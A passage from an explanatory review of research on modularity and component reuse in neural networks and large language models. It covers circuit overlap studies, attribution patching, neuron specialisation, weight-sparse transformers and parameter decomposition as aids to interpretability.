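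EMO separates subjects partly by reducing reuse between them. Wang and colleagues compared how the models used their experts on 24 kinds of web page, with a similarity of 1 meaning identical proportions. For most pairs, the similarity was above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO. Related subjects still shared more experts than unrelated ones, and the early layers showed little division by subject. EMO also uses the same attention heads and always-on expert for every subject. These remain when a user deletes the other experts, so the resulting small models are not independent of one another.

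The experts can also be changed as a group. Wang and colleagues trained a set of 32 experts further, separately from the rest of the model, and then put them back. The full model improved, but it did not do as well as the 32 experts alone.

### Separation, reuse or both?

Csordás and colleagues treated specialisation and reuse as separate properties, and the results for these methods need the same distinction:

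| Method | Separation | Reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on absolute weights | Yes, mainly in deeper layers | Yes, in shared early weights and when researchers recombined the parts |
| Noise that grows with activity | Yes | Not tested, as the functions had nothing in common |
| Data that include all combinations of extremes | Yes, for the variables that neurons encode | Not tested |
| Competition between groups | Yes, most clearly in the last hidden layer | Not tested across tasks |
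| Modules that follow a known structure | Built in | Built in, with measured benefits |
| One pool of experts per document | Yes, between subjects | Yes, in the components that serve all subjects, but less in the experts |

Where reuse appeared, each task's data already had a route to the shared part. The arithmetic rules used the same inputs, the tokens in a language model all pass through the same attention heads, and the designers of modular networks connected the shared modules themselves. None of the experiments tested whether a penalty, noise or competition can lead a network to learn to send data from separate inputs to one shared part. The double-addition network failed at this step.

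## Are large language models made of reusable modules?

Large language models reuse parts across tasks, but how much reuse researchers find depends on the size of the parts they examine. Whole attention heads and MLP blocks often serve many unrelated tasks. The neurons inside the MLP blocks are more specialised, and related tasks share more of them than unrelated tasks do. The evidence that any of these parts are modules is weaker, because their interfaces are mostly unknown.

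### Two tasks that share most of their attention heads

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gave the first clear example of a whole circuit that serves two tasks. The circuit is in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. In the names task, a text introduces Matthew and Robert, then stops just before naming the person Robert gives a ring to, and the model should continue with "Matthew". In the colours task, a text describes three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one of them.

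To find which heads affect the answer, the researchers ran the model on two versions of a prompt with different answers. They replaced one head's output in the first run with its output from the second, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the other answer. They started with the heads that affect the answer directly, then worked backwards to the heads that influence those.

The circuit for the names task works in three steps.

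1. Some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice.
2. Inhibition heads use this to mark Robert as the name to avoid.
3. Mover heads look back at the names, pay less attention to the marked one, and copy the other.

The circuit for the colours task also begins by detecting a repetition, this time of the object in the question, and ends with mover heads that copy a word. In between, "content gatherer" heads pass the mover heads information about which object the question is about. This information directs the mover heads' attention towards a word, whereas the inhibition heads direct attention away from one.

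The two circuits together contain 32 heads and share 25 of them, an overlap of 78 per cent. Only the names circuit uses the three inhibition heads and a "negative mover" head, which makes the model less likely to output the word the head attends to. The three content gatherers are used only in the colours circuit.

GPT-2 Medium answered 49.6 per cent of the colour questions correctly, although it always chose one of the three colours in the question. The inhibition heads were active, but they did not single out the wrong colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, and no correct answer became wrong. They had to know the right answer to do this, so it is not a practical fix. Some of the improvement came directly from the negative mover, which raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent by itself.

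The inhibition heads are better evidence of reuse. Forcing only those three raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the names circuit. The two kinds of head therefore interact in the same way in both tasks, which the overlap figure alone could not show.

The circuit for a third task, completing a range of years such as "1732 to 17" with a later year, overlapped less with the other two. Merullo and colleagues found that four of its 18 parts were also in the colours circuit and three were in the names circuit. But nine of the 18 parts are MLP blocks, which the other two circuits could not contain because the researchers had traced those circuits through attention heads only. If we count only heads, the colours circuit includes four of the nine heads in the years circuit, while the names circuit includes 25 of the 28 heads in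 the colours circuit. The difference is still large, but smaller than the original figures suggest.

### Combining circuits

If circuits are made of reusable parts, we might be able to combine two circuits to perform a third task. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried this with ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying, reversing or repeating them. Their transformer had 58 million parameters and learned only these operations, so it was not a general language model. They trained a mask for each operation to find the neurons it needed, and replaced the activity of all the others with averages.

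The overlap between two circuits was usually 0.20 to 0.30, but it was about 0.4 among the circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end. The circuits were large, so some overlap would occur by chance. The largest used 39 per cent of the neurons' activity, and two random sets of that size would have an overlap of 0.24.

The copying circuit was the smallest, and most of it lay inside the others. Several other circuits could also copy a string, including the one for repeating it. We would expect this if the model reused a copying part, though the researchers leave open whether the larger circuits use it that way.

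Neither the circuit for repeating nor the one for reversing could perform "echo", which adds another copy of the last symbol to a string, but their union could, with 78 per cent accuracy. However, adding parts to a circuit brings it closer to the full model, which can perform every operation. A fair comparison would add the same number of randomly chosen parts to one of the circuits.

Combining circuits could also reduce performance. The reversing circuit reversed up to 96 per cent of strings correctly, but its union with the swapping circuit reversed only 45 per cent. Modules with clean interfaces should not interfere with each other this much. Some of the loss may have come from the averages that replaced the missing parts, because Mondorf and colleagues took them from only one of the two tasks.

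### How attribution patching works

Replacing the activity of each part separately requires at least one run of the model per part, and a large model has more than a million neurons. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these replacements at once. It uses a pair of prompts with different answers and gives each neuron the score

$$\text{score}_i = (z_i - z_i')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i},$$

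where $z_i$ is the neuron's activity on the original prompt, $z_i'$ is its activity on the alternative, and $m$ is the strength of the model's preference for the original answer. The last factor is a slope, which measures how much this preference changes if the neuron's activity rises slightly.

For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Suppose a neuron has an activity of 2 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and the preference for "are" rises by 0.4 for each unit of activity. The neuron's score is (2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron scores zero if it responds to plurals but has no effect on the verb, because its slope is zero, or if it affects the verb but has the same activity for both prompts. The method can therefore only find parts whose activity differs between the two prompts, and choosing different pairs can give a different circuit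 for the same task.

The estimate assumes that a neuron's effect is proportional to the change in its activity. Suppose the model's preference is the tanh of a neuron's activity, which is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the alternative. Replacing the first activity with the second would change the preference by almost 1, but tanh is nearly flat at 3, so the estimate is only 0.03. One improved version, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. With five points from 0 to 2.4, the estimate is about 1.3, which is too high but much closer. Another version, RelP, calculates the slope using modified rules.

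### Shared components, specialised neurons

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used both versions to compare circuits for six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, the names task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of multiple-choice science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge).

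For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers selected the tenth of the model's parts with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of the examples. They then set these parts to zero and measured the model's accuracy on 200 other examples. They did this once with heads and MLP blocks as the parts, and once with single neurons:

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
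|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by disabling a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

The first row measures how consistently a circuit's parts recur across examples. The same components appeared from one addition problem to the next, but most of the neurons changed. The second row measures how specific a circuit is to its task. Disabling the components for addition harmed addition barely more than disabling those for an unrelated task. Disabling a task's own neurons, however, usually harmed that task much more than disabling another task's neurons.

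The selection method made some overlap between circuits unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks. Each circuit contained about a tenth of the components, or roughly 24, and with EAP-IG about 22 of these were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 22 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 18. This overlap cannot fully explain the lack of specificity, because the circuits in the Llama and Qwen models overlapped much less and were still not specific with EAP-IG.

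Addition was a partial exception to the result for components. In a separate test, Li and Subramani compared pairs of tasks and disabled the components that were in one task's circuit but not the other's. Disabling those found only in the addition circuit removed 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on other tasks. For the other five tasks, disabling such components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

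The names task was an exception to the result for neurons, because disabling its circuit did not change accuracy. A further experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests why. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's activity as a few active "features" from a long list. Researchers hope these features separate concepts that superposition mixes together. The features were about as task-specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples.

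Disabling the 256 features that recurred in the names task left accuracy at 100 per cent, but disabling the top features for each example made the right name more than 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the prompt's template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. A model may therefore use a consistent method despite low recurrence, following the same steps with different neurons for "Matthew" and "Robert".

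### Families of related tasks in larger models

Li and Subramani studied only six tasks, few of them related, so they could not learn much about how similar tasks share neurons. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They sorted the tasks into four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning, and social reasoning. They associate each domain with a separate network in the human brain.

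For each task, they added up each neuron's attribution scores over all examples and selected the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest totals. The average overlap was 12.9 per cent for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for two tasks in different domains. When they grouped the tasks using only the overlaps, the groups closely matched the four domains.

The researchers then tested whether the neurons mattered. They ran the model on one task while giving the neurons selected for another task the activity they would have had on a prompt with a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points if the two tasks were in the same domain, and by 2.5 points if they were not. The results by domain were:

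| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning has the most tasks, so it accounts for about two thirds of the within-domain pairs and has the most weight in the averages. If each domain counted equally, the average within-domain loss would be 19 points. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

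Another possible explanation is that tasks in the same domain have similar wording. To test this, Han and colleagues used four methods to group the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the domains, the best of these methods scored 0.39 and grouping by neurons scored 0.78, so the neurons reflect more than wording.

They also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which does well on the language tasks but fails at most of the others, often preferring the same answer for both prompts in a pair. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. This is good evidence that the tasks and the method do not automatically produce the finer divisions, but it doesn't show that the divisions make a model better at reasoning. GPT-2 small is about 200 times smaller than the smallest other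 model, and a model that cannot do a task has no working circuit for the analysis to find.

Han and colleagues suggest that the specialisation prevents different kinds of reasoning from interfering with each other, but they did not test this explanation. They argue that it cannot come from a need to save energy, as it might in brains, because nothing in a language model's training penalises active neurons.

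### Why the results differ

The two 2026 studies agree about neurons more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that a task depends much more on some neurons than on others, and that these neurons are not the ones that matter most for unrelated tasks. The main differences are in what they compared:

| | Li and Subramani | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Components and neurons | Neurons |
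| Tasks | Six, mostly unrelated | 46, in four domains |
| How a neuron entered a task's circuit | Among the top 10% in at least half of the examples | Among the top 0.1% in total score |
| What replaced a disabled part's activity | Zero | Activity from a prompt with a different answer |
| Main comparison | A task's own circuit with other tasks' circuits | Circuits from the same domain with circuits from other domains |

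The size of the parts explains the sharpest contrast. A single MLP block in these models contains thousands of neurons. If addition uses some of them and the names task uses others, both tasks need the block, even if they share no neurons. Components can therefore have low specificity even when the neurons inside them are highly specialised.

The selection threshold also affects how specialised the neurons appear. When Han and colleagues widened their selection from the top 0.05 per cent of neurons to the top 5 per cent, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across domains fell from 5.4 to 1.4. When Li and Subramani selected 30 per cent of neurons per example instead of 10, the extra harm from disabling a task's own neurons fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points with EAP-IG. In both studies, lower-ranked neurons served a wider range of tasks than the highest-scoring ones.

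Han and colleagues' total scores also do not show variation between examples. A neuron could be included in a circuit because it mattered a lot in a few examples, even if it did nothing in the rest. Their results therefore do not conflict with Li and Subramani's finding that most neurons change from one example to the next.

Low overlap can also be misleading when circuits differ in size. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani's neuron-level circuit for the multiple-choice colour questions had about 6,900 neurons, while the one for ARC Challenge had about 170. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, they would overlap by only 2.5 per cent. The colour circuit contained about 16 per cent of the neurons in the average circuit for another task, although it made up only 3 per cent of the model's neurons. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting the same number of neurons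 for every task. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.05 per cent, so the 3.0 per cent they found across domains is small but well above chance.

The choice of prompt pairs may matter just as much. For multiple-choice questions, Li and Subramani's alternative prompt only reordered the answers, so that a different letter was correct. Neurons that recall the relevant science may be similarly active on both prompts and so receive low scores. The ARC circuits therefore probably contain more neurons that choose a letter than neurons that work out the science. ARC Easy and ARC Challenge were the only two tasks with substantial neuron overlap, but that overlap may not reflect similar scientific reasoning.

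Han and colleagues' pairs have a similar weakness in some tasks. In three of their four logic tasks, one prompt in each pair asks which statement is right and the other asks which is wrong. Neurons that distinguish "right" from "wrong" could create an overlap among these tasks even if the model reused no logical steps. Comparing the general similarity of prompts does not rule this out. A better check would use several kinds of pair for each task, such as one that changes the question and one that changes a premise, and keep only the neurons that score highly on all of them.

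The method of disabling neurons changes the size of the effect but not its direction. Substituting activity from a prompt with a different answer pushes the model towards that answer, while setting a neuron to zero mostly removes information. When Han and colleagues set neurons to zero in one of their models, losses within domains ranged from 1.5 to 8.5 points but were still larger than losses across domains.

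Li and Subramani used two versions of attribution patching, EAP-IG and RelP, and the circuits the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. At the component level, EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped more, by 0.56 on average. The contrast between components and neurons appeared with both methods, so it is more trustworthy than any particular circuit.

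### A shared algorithm, or a part that every task needs?

Li and Subramani object that earlier studies treated shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm without checking whether every task needs those components. Tasks can also need the same component without sharing an algorithm, just as all of a computer's programs need its power supply.

In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. One of the three attention heads attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about the task. Another attended mainly to the parts of the text relevant to the task, giving 34 per cent of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47 per cent to the names in the names task. This head may perform one operation with many uses, as Anderson proposes for brain circuits, but its attention shows only where it gets information,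 not what it does with that information.

A part that every task needs is still reused. If it solves a subproblem common to all text, such as working out which noun a pronoun refers to, it is what we would expect from the argument for reuse. Ablation alone does not distinguish such a part from one whose loss disrupts everything that comes later. Ablating a whole MLP block also does not show whether the block contains one shared solution or several separate ones.

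The evidence from Merullo and colleagues is stronger because they identified what the heads do and predicted how changing some would affect others. The circuits they found may still contain parts that most tasks need. They could check this by disabling the 25 shared heads and testing the model on tasks that involve no copying. If performance fell as much on those tasks as on copying tasks, the heads would not be specialised for choosing a word to copy.

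A similar ambiguity affects *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026). The researchers gave the language model Pythia-410M strings with different numbers of two symbols and measured how the numbers changed its preference between "yes" and "no". They selected eight attention heads responsible for much of this change. Then they gave the model 16 reports in ordinary English, such as that an item was open or not closed, and asked whether more reports supported one state than the other. Disabling the eight heads reduced accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 points for random heads from the same layers.

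The heads matter in both settings. They might weigh evidence in any form, or just help the model choose between "yes" and "no", which both tasks require. Disabling them on yes-or-no questions with no evidence to weigh would help separate these explanations. The same study gives a reason not to assume that the model has a general part for counting evidence. Heads that Li and colleagues selected for one order of the symbols sometimes transferred well to another order, but in other cases replacing their activity there matched the expected change less well than leaving the model alone.

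Overlap is also an imperfect guide to shared algorithms because two circuits can share many parts and do different jobs, or do similar jobs without sharing many parts. The second case may be a form of copying. Among the string operations, reversing, swapping and shifting had some of the most similar circuits, but these circuits were worse than others at performing one another's tasks. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared five tasks on the rules and forms of language with five that use language for other purposes. The circuits for the first five did not overlap especially strongly, yet they were better at one another's tasks than at the other five.

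### Do specialised neurons form modules?

Han and colleagues describe the organisation they found as modular, and their ablation results show some functional modularity. The evidence is clearest for language, where disabling the neurons for one task lowered scores on other language tasks by 20.4 points but barely affected reasoning. When they disabled language neurons while a model wrote freely about a rubber band, it made grammatical mistakes but its physics stayed correct. Disabling physical-reasoning neurons instead led to physics mistakes in grammatical text. This supports the view that the two sets of neurons have separate functions, although the demonstration used only one question.

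But the neurons for a domain are better described as a collection of partly overlapping sets than as a single set that all its tasks use. An average overlap of 12.9 per cent means that two tasks in the same domain share only about 23 per cent of their selected neurons. The rest may be specific to one task or belong to smaller groups within the domain, such as arithmetic.

Han and colleagues also didn't isolate the neurons to test whether they could do a task without most of the model, as Wang and colleagues did with the expert subsets in EMO. The largest gap in the evidence concerns the neurons' interface with the rest of the model. Neurons for different domains mostly sit in the same middle and late layers, where they read from and write to the same residual stream. The interface would be narrow if physical-reasoning neurons, for example, received a description of the scene through a few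 combinations of the stream's numbers and returned a conclusion through a few others. But they might exchange hundreds of signals with the rest of the model, which would make them specialised but not separable. The inhibition and mover heads in GPT-2 Medium come closer to having a known interface, because researchers have identified a signal that passes between them and can predict its effect.

Researchers could look for an interface by finding the combinations of numbers in the stream that most affect a domain's neurons, then replacing only those combinations with their values from a prompt with a different answer. If replacing a few of them changed the neurons' contribution as much as replacing the whole stream, the interface would be narrow on the input side. A similar test could check the output side. If the same few combinations had this effect across many tasks in the domain, the neurons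 would be a good candidate for a reusable module.

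## Does modularity make a network easier to understand?

To understand a trained network, an analyst has to find parts small enough to explain, then work out how they combine. Modules make this easier because the analyst can study each one separately and needs to know only its interface to see how it affects the rest of the network. Reuse also helps, since the analyst has to explain a part only once, however many tasks use it.

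The earlier example with ten subproblems and 45 tasks shows how much work each property saves the analyst. The solution to each subproblem takes 100 parameters, and nine tasks need it. As a crude measure, suppose the analyst must check every pair of parameters that might interact inside a part. A part with 100 parameters has 4,950 such pairs.

| Design | Pairs to check |
|---|---|
| Ten separate parts, each serving nine tasks | 49,500 |
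| Two separate parts for every task, 90 in all | 445,500 |
| One dense part of 1,000 parameters, serving all tasks | 499,500 |

The first design has both modules and reuse. The second lacks only reuse and the third lacks only internal modules, but an analyst has nine or ten times as much to check in either of them as in the first.

The two large figures may be too high. An analyst who recognises a copy of a familiar part can check it faster than an unfamiliar part, although copies that a network learned separately may not look alike. The dense part may also be less tangled than it looks. If it consists of ten separate solutions whose outputs a matrix has mixed, an analyst who finds the matrix can undo the mixing and study the solutions one by one. Much of the research on understanding networks is a search for descriptions that separate the parts in this way.

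### Why networks might have readable modules

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that such parts should exist and that people should be able to recognise them. He starts from Kashtan and Alon's experiments, in which circuits developed a module for each subproblem their changing goals shared. He extends this to any system that selection or training shapes towards a goal, including brains and trained networks. In his view, the structure of such a system comes to match the structure of its environment, so people who know the environment should find the system's parts familiar.

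The first half of this argument depends on the evidence about changing goals, which is mixed. The second half has a separate gap, because the tasks determine which features of the environment matter, and these may not be the ones people have words for. Suppose a network is shown objects that are red or blue and round or square. One task is to detect red objects, and another is to detect objects that are either red circles or blue squares. A network with one module for each task would be perfectly modular, but it would have no module for shape. If the second task had a practical meaning, such as detecting edible objects, someone who knew this could recognise the module. Wentworth's claim allows for that, since it is about people familiar with the environment. It gives less reason to expect recognisable modules in networks trained on data that nobody understands well.

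Research on large language models offers some support for his view. Han and colleagues found that neurons important for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning fell into groups that roughly matched those four human categories.

Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about AI alignment, advises analysts to look for the interfaces first. If two specialised parts cooperate, one must send messages that determine what the other does, and each message must always have the same meaning. In his example, a customer orders a sculpture from an artist. There are too many possible sculptures to give each one a number, so the order specifies how many figures there should be, then the height and expression of each. Anyone who learns this format can read every order, including those for sculptures nobody has made yet. Ruthenis therefore expects decoding a network's internal formats to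 explain much more than decoding its features one at a time.

This argument assumes that the network has specialised parts with a definite channel between them, but complicated systems can work without clear boundaries. For example, one function in the database program MySQL has more than 1,500 lines of code and refers to hundreds of variables.

A network may also use several formats for the same information. Some of the networks that Csordás and colleagues trained had two codes for the same symbol, so someone who had decoded only one would have misread the other.

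Different parts of a network can use the same signal in different ways. Suppose one part is active for the words "April", "May" and "June". A second part uses this signal only in text about dates, as evidence of a month, while a third uses it only in text about people, as evidence of a first name. Knowing that the first part detects "April", "May" and "June" does not explain either use. If nine tasks each use a shared part in their own way, the analyst must explain the part once and its use nine times, so reuse saves less work than the table suggests.

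### Clusters of neurons

Researchers first looked for modules in trained networks by trying to divide the neurons into clusters. Filan and colleagues (2021) looked for structural modules, and Golechha and colleagues (2025) later trained networks to have clustered weights. Clustering leaves an analyst fewer connections to trace, but it makes a network easier to understand only if the clusters do separate jobs. In Béna and Goodman's networks, the match between clusters and jobs can be weak even when Q is high.

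*Neural Sculpting* tested ordinary training on logical functions with known structure. In one function, two outputs depended on one pair of inputs and two other outputs depended on another pair. To measure the link between an input and an output, the researchers multiplied the sizes of the weights along each path between them in the trained network, then added up the products. Links between unrelated inputs and outputs were clearly weaker than links between related ones in networks with one hidden layer, but not in networks with two or three.

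Another function had 16 outputs that drew on two shared intermediate answers. Hidden layers of three and two neurons were enough to learn it, yet wider networks spread the computation over nearly all their neurons. Removing as many connections as possible without losing accuracy was enough to reveal the structure in the first function, but in this one the researchers had to remove as many neurons as they could first. Their path score ignores the signs of weights, so it counts paths that cancel each other out, a difficulty that an analyst reading the weights would also face.

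The modules an analyst finds also depend on how they define similarity between neurons. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared several ways of grouping the neurons in simple networks. Some methods grouped neurons that responded similarly to changes in the input, and others grouped neurons that had similar effects on the output. Methods of the same kind usually produced similar groupings, but the groupings from different kinds hardly matched, even though both kinds often found clear clusters in networks trained with dropout.

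In a network that reads handwritten digits, two neurons might respond to the same pen strokes, but one makes the answer "3" more likely and the other makes "8" more likely. Grouping neurons by what they respond to would put these two in one module, while grouping them by their effect on the answer would separate them. A description of a part with a narrow interface needs to cover both what the part responds to and what it affects.

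### Networks with very few connections

One approach to making networks easier to understand is to train them with fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

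They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still gave good answers when they froze everything else at its average activity. These circuits consisted of single neurons and single channels, the individual numbers that attention heads and the residual stream carry. Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing just the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

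The clearest example is a circuit that closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark, single or double. It has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works in two steps.

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

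Gao and colleagues also counted the connections that link the circuit's main parts to the rest of the network. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41, and this circuit uses nine of them. This count comes close to measuring the interface, which is narrow enough to inspect by hand.

Other circuits had wider interfaces. The one that determines whether to close one list or two nested lists uses six channels with 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues thought it would be hard to trace without examples of the task. But after tracing it, they could predict its mistakes. The model estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a longer list dilutes the signal. As predicted, the model closed too few brackets at the end of long nested lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which is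 some evidence that they use a similar method.

Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable models. Interpreting each of three circuits, which were among the simplest, still took about a day of a researcher's time.

Small circuits show that each behaviour depends on few connections, but this is not quite what the argument for modules requires. A circuit's size does not show whether its parts also serve other behaviours, or do the same job there. Some of the nodes had one meaning across all the training data, and others did not. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models have a meaning that people can state, far more than in an ordinary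 model. But it also reports that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, which is the same problem as with "April".

Gao and colleagues studied ordinary models by training sparse models alongside them, with linear maps that translate activity between the two. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type. A model that is easier to understand could therefore help explain one that is harder to understand, though Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

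### Looking for modules in the weights

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find the parts of an ordinary network without retraining it. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers and try to write it as a sum of simpler lists. Each simpler list should represent one mechanism. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue across many neurons in several layers, but a single list could contain all the weights involved. If so, removing that list should change the network's output only when the fact is relevant.

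A decomposition is good in their sense if the pieces add up to the original weights, each input needs as few pieces as possible, and each piece is as simple as possible.

The mixed neurons $u = a + b$ and $v = a - b$ show how this could reveal hidden parts. The weights that compute them from $a$ and $b$ are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

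The first piece reads only $a$ and the second reads only $b$, although both write to both neurons. When $b$ is zero, the network needs only the first piece. If the weights were divided by neuron instead, with one piece for $u$ and one for $v$, the network would need both pieces whenever $a$ or $b$ was active. The preference for few pieces therefore favours the division into $a$ and $b$. If $a$ and $b$ were always active together, every input would need two pieces under either division, so the preference would not favour either one.

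Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including one that stored concepts in superposition and one that spread its computations over several layers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a later version of the method to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. As in the equation, each piece reads one combination of numbers and writes another. The model needed about 10,000 pieces in total, but only 205 on average for each token.

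Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they assume some modularity, since their method could not decompose a network that used all its mechanisms on every input. They assume only that different inputs use different parts, not that the parts have narrow interfaces. The results still test this assumption, because a decomposition of a network without such parts should either need many pieces per token or approximate the network poorly.

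The approximation was imperfect. The original model had a prediction error of 2.71. Using all the pieces together gave an error of 2.72, but using only those the method identified as necessary for each token raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02. The original model had reached that level after about a tenth of its training.

A harder test requires the model to keep working when the pieces that are unnecessary for an input are kept, partly removed or fully removed, in any combination. Without this requirement, a decomposition could reproduce all the outputs by using a separate piece for every training example, which would explain nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the combinations of partial removals that most changed the model's predictions. On a scale where 0 means identical, the predictions differed from the original by 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and by 25 after 160 steps.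 Some combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces thus have a large effect, so an analyst cannot always study the necessary ones by themselves.

The number of pieces also seems to depend on the model and not just on the method's settings, which gives more reason to trust the pieces. When the researchers allowed the method eight times as many pieces, it still used between 6,500 and 7,000, by a somewhat stricter count. Transcoders, a popular alternative that trains a wider substitute for each MLP block, used more features whenever they were allowed more.

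The decomposition also revealed a reused part that analysing the model one attention head at a time would split up. Many heads in the model's second layer attend to recent tokens. One pair of pieces, which spans those heads, produces most of this behaviour, and removing the interaction between the two pieces destroyed the attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown it. The same pair helps the model close an angle bracket by carrying information forward from the opening bracket. An analyst who understands the pair can apply that explanation wherever the model uses information from the previous few tokens.

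The bracket example also suggests that a circuit may look small only because the test was lenient. When Bushnaq and colleagues simply removed everything else, 14 pieces were enough to predict the closing bracket, but that circuit failed completely under the search for damaging combinations. Using the stricter test, they found a circuit of 162 pieces for the same prediction at an earlier point in the text. Gao and colleagues froze the unused parts of their models at a single average value, so their circuits might also grow under a stricter test.

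### Are single neurons already readable?

Researchers use sparse training and parameter decomposition because they believe the neurons of ordinary networks are too mixed to interpret. Several studies challenged that belief in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that they could describe a model's computation about as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, so replacing the neurons may help less than researchers hoped.

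In October, Nick Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimates that about 90 per cent of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activity count separately, and that another 7 per cent have two related jobs. He thinks many neurons look mixed because they start with one meaning and extend from it to others. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He offers this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

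In the companion study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues quantified the claim in one mixture-of-experts model. When they switched off the 92 per cent of expert neurons with the weakest activity for each token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given a description, another model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. A vague description might also do well on this test, because random text is easier to rule out than closely related text.

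In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in error to the same 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 38 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron had a clear meaning, no analyst could follow a computation with 286,000 active parts without grouping them.

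### What clean neurons would show

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely, both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of what activates this neuron does not include "John". The neuron therefore looks mixed when judged by its inputs, even though it does one job when judged by its output. It is also a small, clear case of reuse, because two unrelated facts use the same neuron for the same purpose.

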